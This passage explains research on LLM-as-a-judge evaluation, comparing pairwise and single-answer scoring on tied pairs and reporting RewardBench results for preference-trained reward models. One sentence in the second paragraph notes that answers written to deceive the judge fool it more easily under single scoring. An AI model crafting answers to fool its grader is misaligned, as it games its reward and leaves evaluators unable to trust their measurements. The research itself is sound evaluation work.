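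These answers had no objectively correct ranking, and o3-mini may have improved some of them. In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues avoided this problem by using prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only those rules. Both answers in each pair followed all of the rules, so the right verdict was a tie. When the judges scored each answer separately, they gave ties in 85–93% of cases. When they compared the two answers directly, they gave ties in only 2–7% of cases, although the instructions allowed ties.

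Single scores were clearly more accurate for these pairs, but a judge that gives most answers the same score will also miss small, real differences. This experiment can't show how often that happens, because the answers were equally good. Earlier work cited in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also found that answers written to deceive the judge fool it more easily when it scores them one at a time. The four judges are small or old by today's standards, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models.

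Wang and colleagues trained some models to read two answers and choose the better one, with or without a written explanation. The best of these scored 90.0 on RewardBench, a test in which the better answer is known, compared with 92.7 for the scaled Bradley–Terry model, which learned from the same preferences but scores each answer separately. Explanations made the results worse. A model can therefore learn from comparisons without having to make comparisons when it is used. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that also learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers, but outputs a probability for each possible rating of a single answer.
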